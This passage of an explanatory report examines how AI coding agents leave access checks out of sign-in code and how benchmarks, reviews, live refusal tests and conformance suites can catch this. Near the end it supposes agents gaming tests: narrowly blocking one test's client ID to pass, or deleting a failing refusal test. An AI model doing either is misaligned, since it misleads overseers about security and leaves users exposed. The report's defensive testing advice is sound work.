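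The researchers tested FLINT on 69 pairs of vulnerable and repaired endpoints. The model alone flagged 46.7% of the vulnerable versions on average, and FLINT flagged 85.2%. When the researchers counted only FLINT's most confident findings, it still found more flaws than the model alone and raised fewer false alarms. FLINT also found 112 previously unknown vulnerabilities in popular applications, which the researchers reported to the developers.

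Neither ABSENTIA nor FLINT checks for mistakes in authentication. FLINT assumes that the application has correctly identified the user, so it wouldn't detect that the dashboard accepts the shoe shop's token.

Human review doesn't reliably fill these gaps. In *Trust but Verify?*, Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala (2026) studied 4,022 pull requests from coding agents and found that human and automated reviews missed 81.1% of the leaked passwords and keys before the changes were merged. People introduced about two-thirds of these secrets themselves. Missing permission checks are probably even easier to overlook.

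Careful review is also expensive. Nobody can tell in advance which solutions are secure, so someone has to review all of them. Haynes estimates that reading Fable 5.1's 156 working solutions would cost about $7,800, compared with $672 to produce the code. This assumes half an hour per solution at $100 an hour.

### Where each method gets the intended rule

To find a missing access rule, a method needs some source for what the rule should be. Static analysis, model-based review, live testing and conformance suites use different sources, so they suit different kinds of rules.

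| Method | Protocol rules | Policy rules | Project rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | Someone can write a pattern once for many applications | Only if the owner supplies the rule | Can find routes without a particular check, if the team names the check |
| Model-based review | The model may know the standard | The model infers the rule from the code and may be wrong | The model can read the rule in nearby code |
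| Live testing with several accounts | Only if the tester supplies faulty tokens | Shows who gets in, but the owner must say who should | Covers only the routes that the test reaches |
| OAuth conformance suite | The published standard supplies the rules | None | None |

The static analyzers scored 0 out of 30, which shows that generic patterns work badly for authorization. According to Duarte and colleagues, the analyzers' authorization rules test whether a framework's usual check is present, but can't tell whether it is the right check for a particular record. Pattern matching is more promising for a narrow project rule. If Larkfield knows that every route must call one session function, a simple pattern can list the routes that don't.

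Model-based review can recover a rule if the application contains some evidence of it. If 79 routes check the session and one doesn't, a model can reasonably conclude that the missing check is a mistake. But if an agent built the whole dashboard and never restricted it to Larkfield accounts, the code contains no evidence that outsiders should be kept out. A reviewer would need the original request, which contained the word "staff", or the file where Larkfield recorded its decision.

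In live testing, someone signs in with different accounts, sends the same requests to the running application and compares the responses. If a driver and a payroll clerk receive the same payroll page, someone at Larkfield still has to say that they shouldn't. Unlike a code review, a live test also covers settings outside the code. If somebody switches the Google project from "Internal" to "External", Carla can sign in even though the code hasn't changed.

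An OAuth conformance suite acts as the other party in a sign-in to test whether a program follows the published standard. A suite for relying parties can act as an identity provider, send the application a token with the wrong audience, and check that the application rejects it. This makes it well suited to finding protocol checks that agents might omit. OAuch, which produced the earlier figure on return addresses, tests identity providers instead.

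The dashboard could pass a conformance suite even if it admits outsiders. Carla's token follows the standard, so a relying party that admits her can still conform to it. No public study appears to have run a conformance suite on sign-in code written by coding agents, although doing so would directly measure how often they omit the audience check.

### Known weaknesses and applicable requirements

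Benchmarks such as SusVibes have a similar limit. Farinha argues that a security benchmark shows only whether code has the weaknesses its tests can detect, not whether it meets the requirements that apply to it. Farinha therefore proposes measuring conformance, the share of applicable requirements that a program meets.

The difference is easy to see in a small example. Let *R* be the set of requirements that apply to an application and *T* the set that a benchmark tests. A perfect score is evidence about the requirements in both sets:

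covered = |*R* ∩ *T*| / |*R*|

If 12 access requirements apply to Larkfield's dashboard and the benchmark tests seven of them, a perfect score leaves five untested, and the domain restriction could be one of those. Most SusVibes tasks test for one historical flaw each, so a solution that passes may still contain other flaws.

Farinha has a stake in this argument because Farinha wrote a manual of requirements that such a measurement could use. The argument is still sound for access rules, because a general benchmark can't include Larkfield's decision about contractors.

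The main objection is about how to establish that a program meets a requirement. A person or a model comparing the code with a list may accept a check that has no effect, as in the example of the customer's profile. A test that runs the program and gets into the payroll as a driver is much harder to dispute. In SecureVibeBench, Chen and colleagues similarly call code "vulnerable" if a program demonstrates the known flaw by running the code, but only "suspicious" if a static analyzer raises a new warning, because such warnings are often false.

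Bai and colleagues give another reason not to trust a defence just because it is present. They estimated a higher risk of exploitation for defences that didn't work than for missing ones, with average scores of 17.7 and 10.7 out of 100. These scores are only a rough guide because they come from a formula based on patterns in the code, not from actual attacks.

A failed refusal test shows that the dashboard let in someone who should have been kept out, but a passed one covers only the account and route it tried. Some requirements are also hard to test from outside, such as the rule that the client secret must not be in the source code.

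The two approaches work better together. The list of requirements determines what to test, and running the program shows whether it meets each requirement in the cases tried. For example, the tests with Ana, Ben and Carla check Larkfield's rule that only its own accounts may enter. For requirements that no test can cover, a review of the code is still the best available evidence.

### Measuring the gap and closing it

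SusVibes hides its security tests from the agent. The agent can run the program and correct its errors, but it gets no feedback about missing access checks. The score therefore measures what the agent leaves out without that feedback, and the hidden tests don't improve the code.

The same tests can help agents add missing checks if they see the results while they are still working. Aider did better on general coding tasks when Rawal and colleagues let it retry after failed tests, but nobody appears to have tested whether refusal tests lead agents to add a missing audience check or domain restriction. The method should suit these rules well, because the failure message can show which user was wrongly let in.

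However, a pass is weaker evidence once the agent has seen the test. An agent could pass the shoe shop test by blocking only that shop's client ID, which would leave the dashboard open to tokens from every other application. Larkfield's developer can guard against this by holding back a few tests, such as one with a token for a photo-printing site, and running them only after the agent has finished.

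Findings from a model-based reviewer need more care than failed tests. About half of ABSENTIA's findings remained unconfirmed, so an agent that automatically "fixed" all of them might lock out people who should have access. ABSENTIA therefore leaves the decision to the application's maintainers. Later audits re-examine only routes with changes in their code or in the files that code depends on, which makes repeating the audit more practical as the application grows.

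Refusal tests can run after every change. If an agent removes the domain check during a later repair, the test with Carla's account will fail before the new version goes live. The agent might then delete the test, so Larkfield should require a person to approve any change to the refusal tests.
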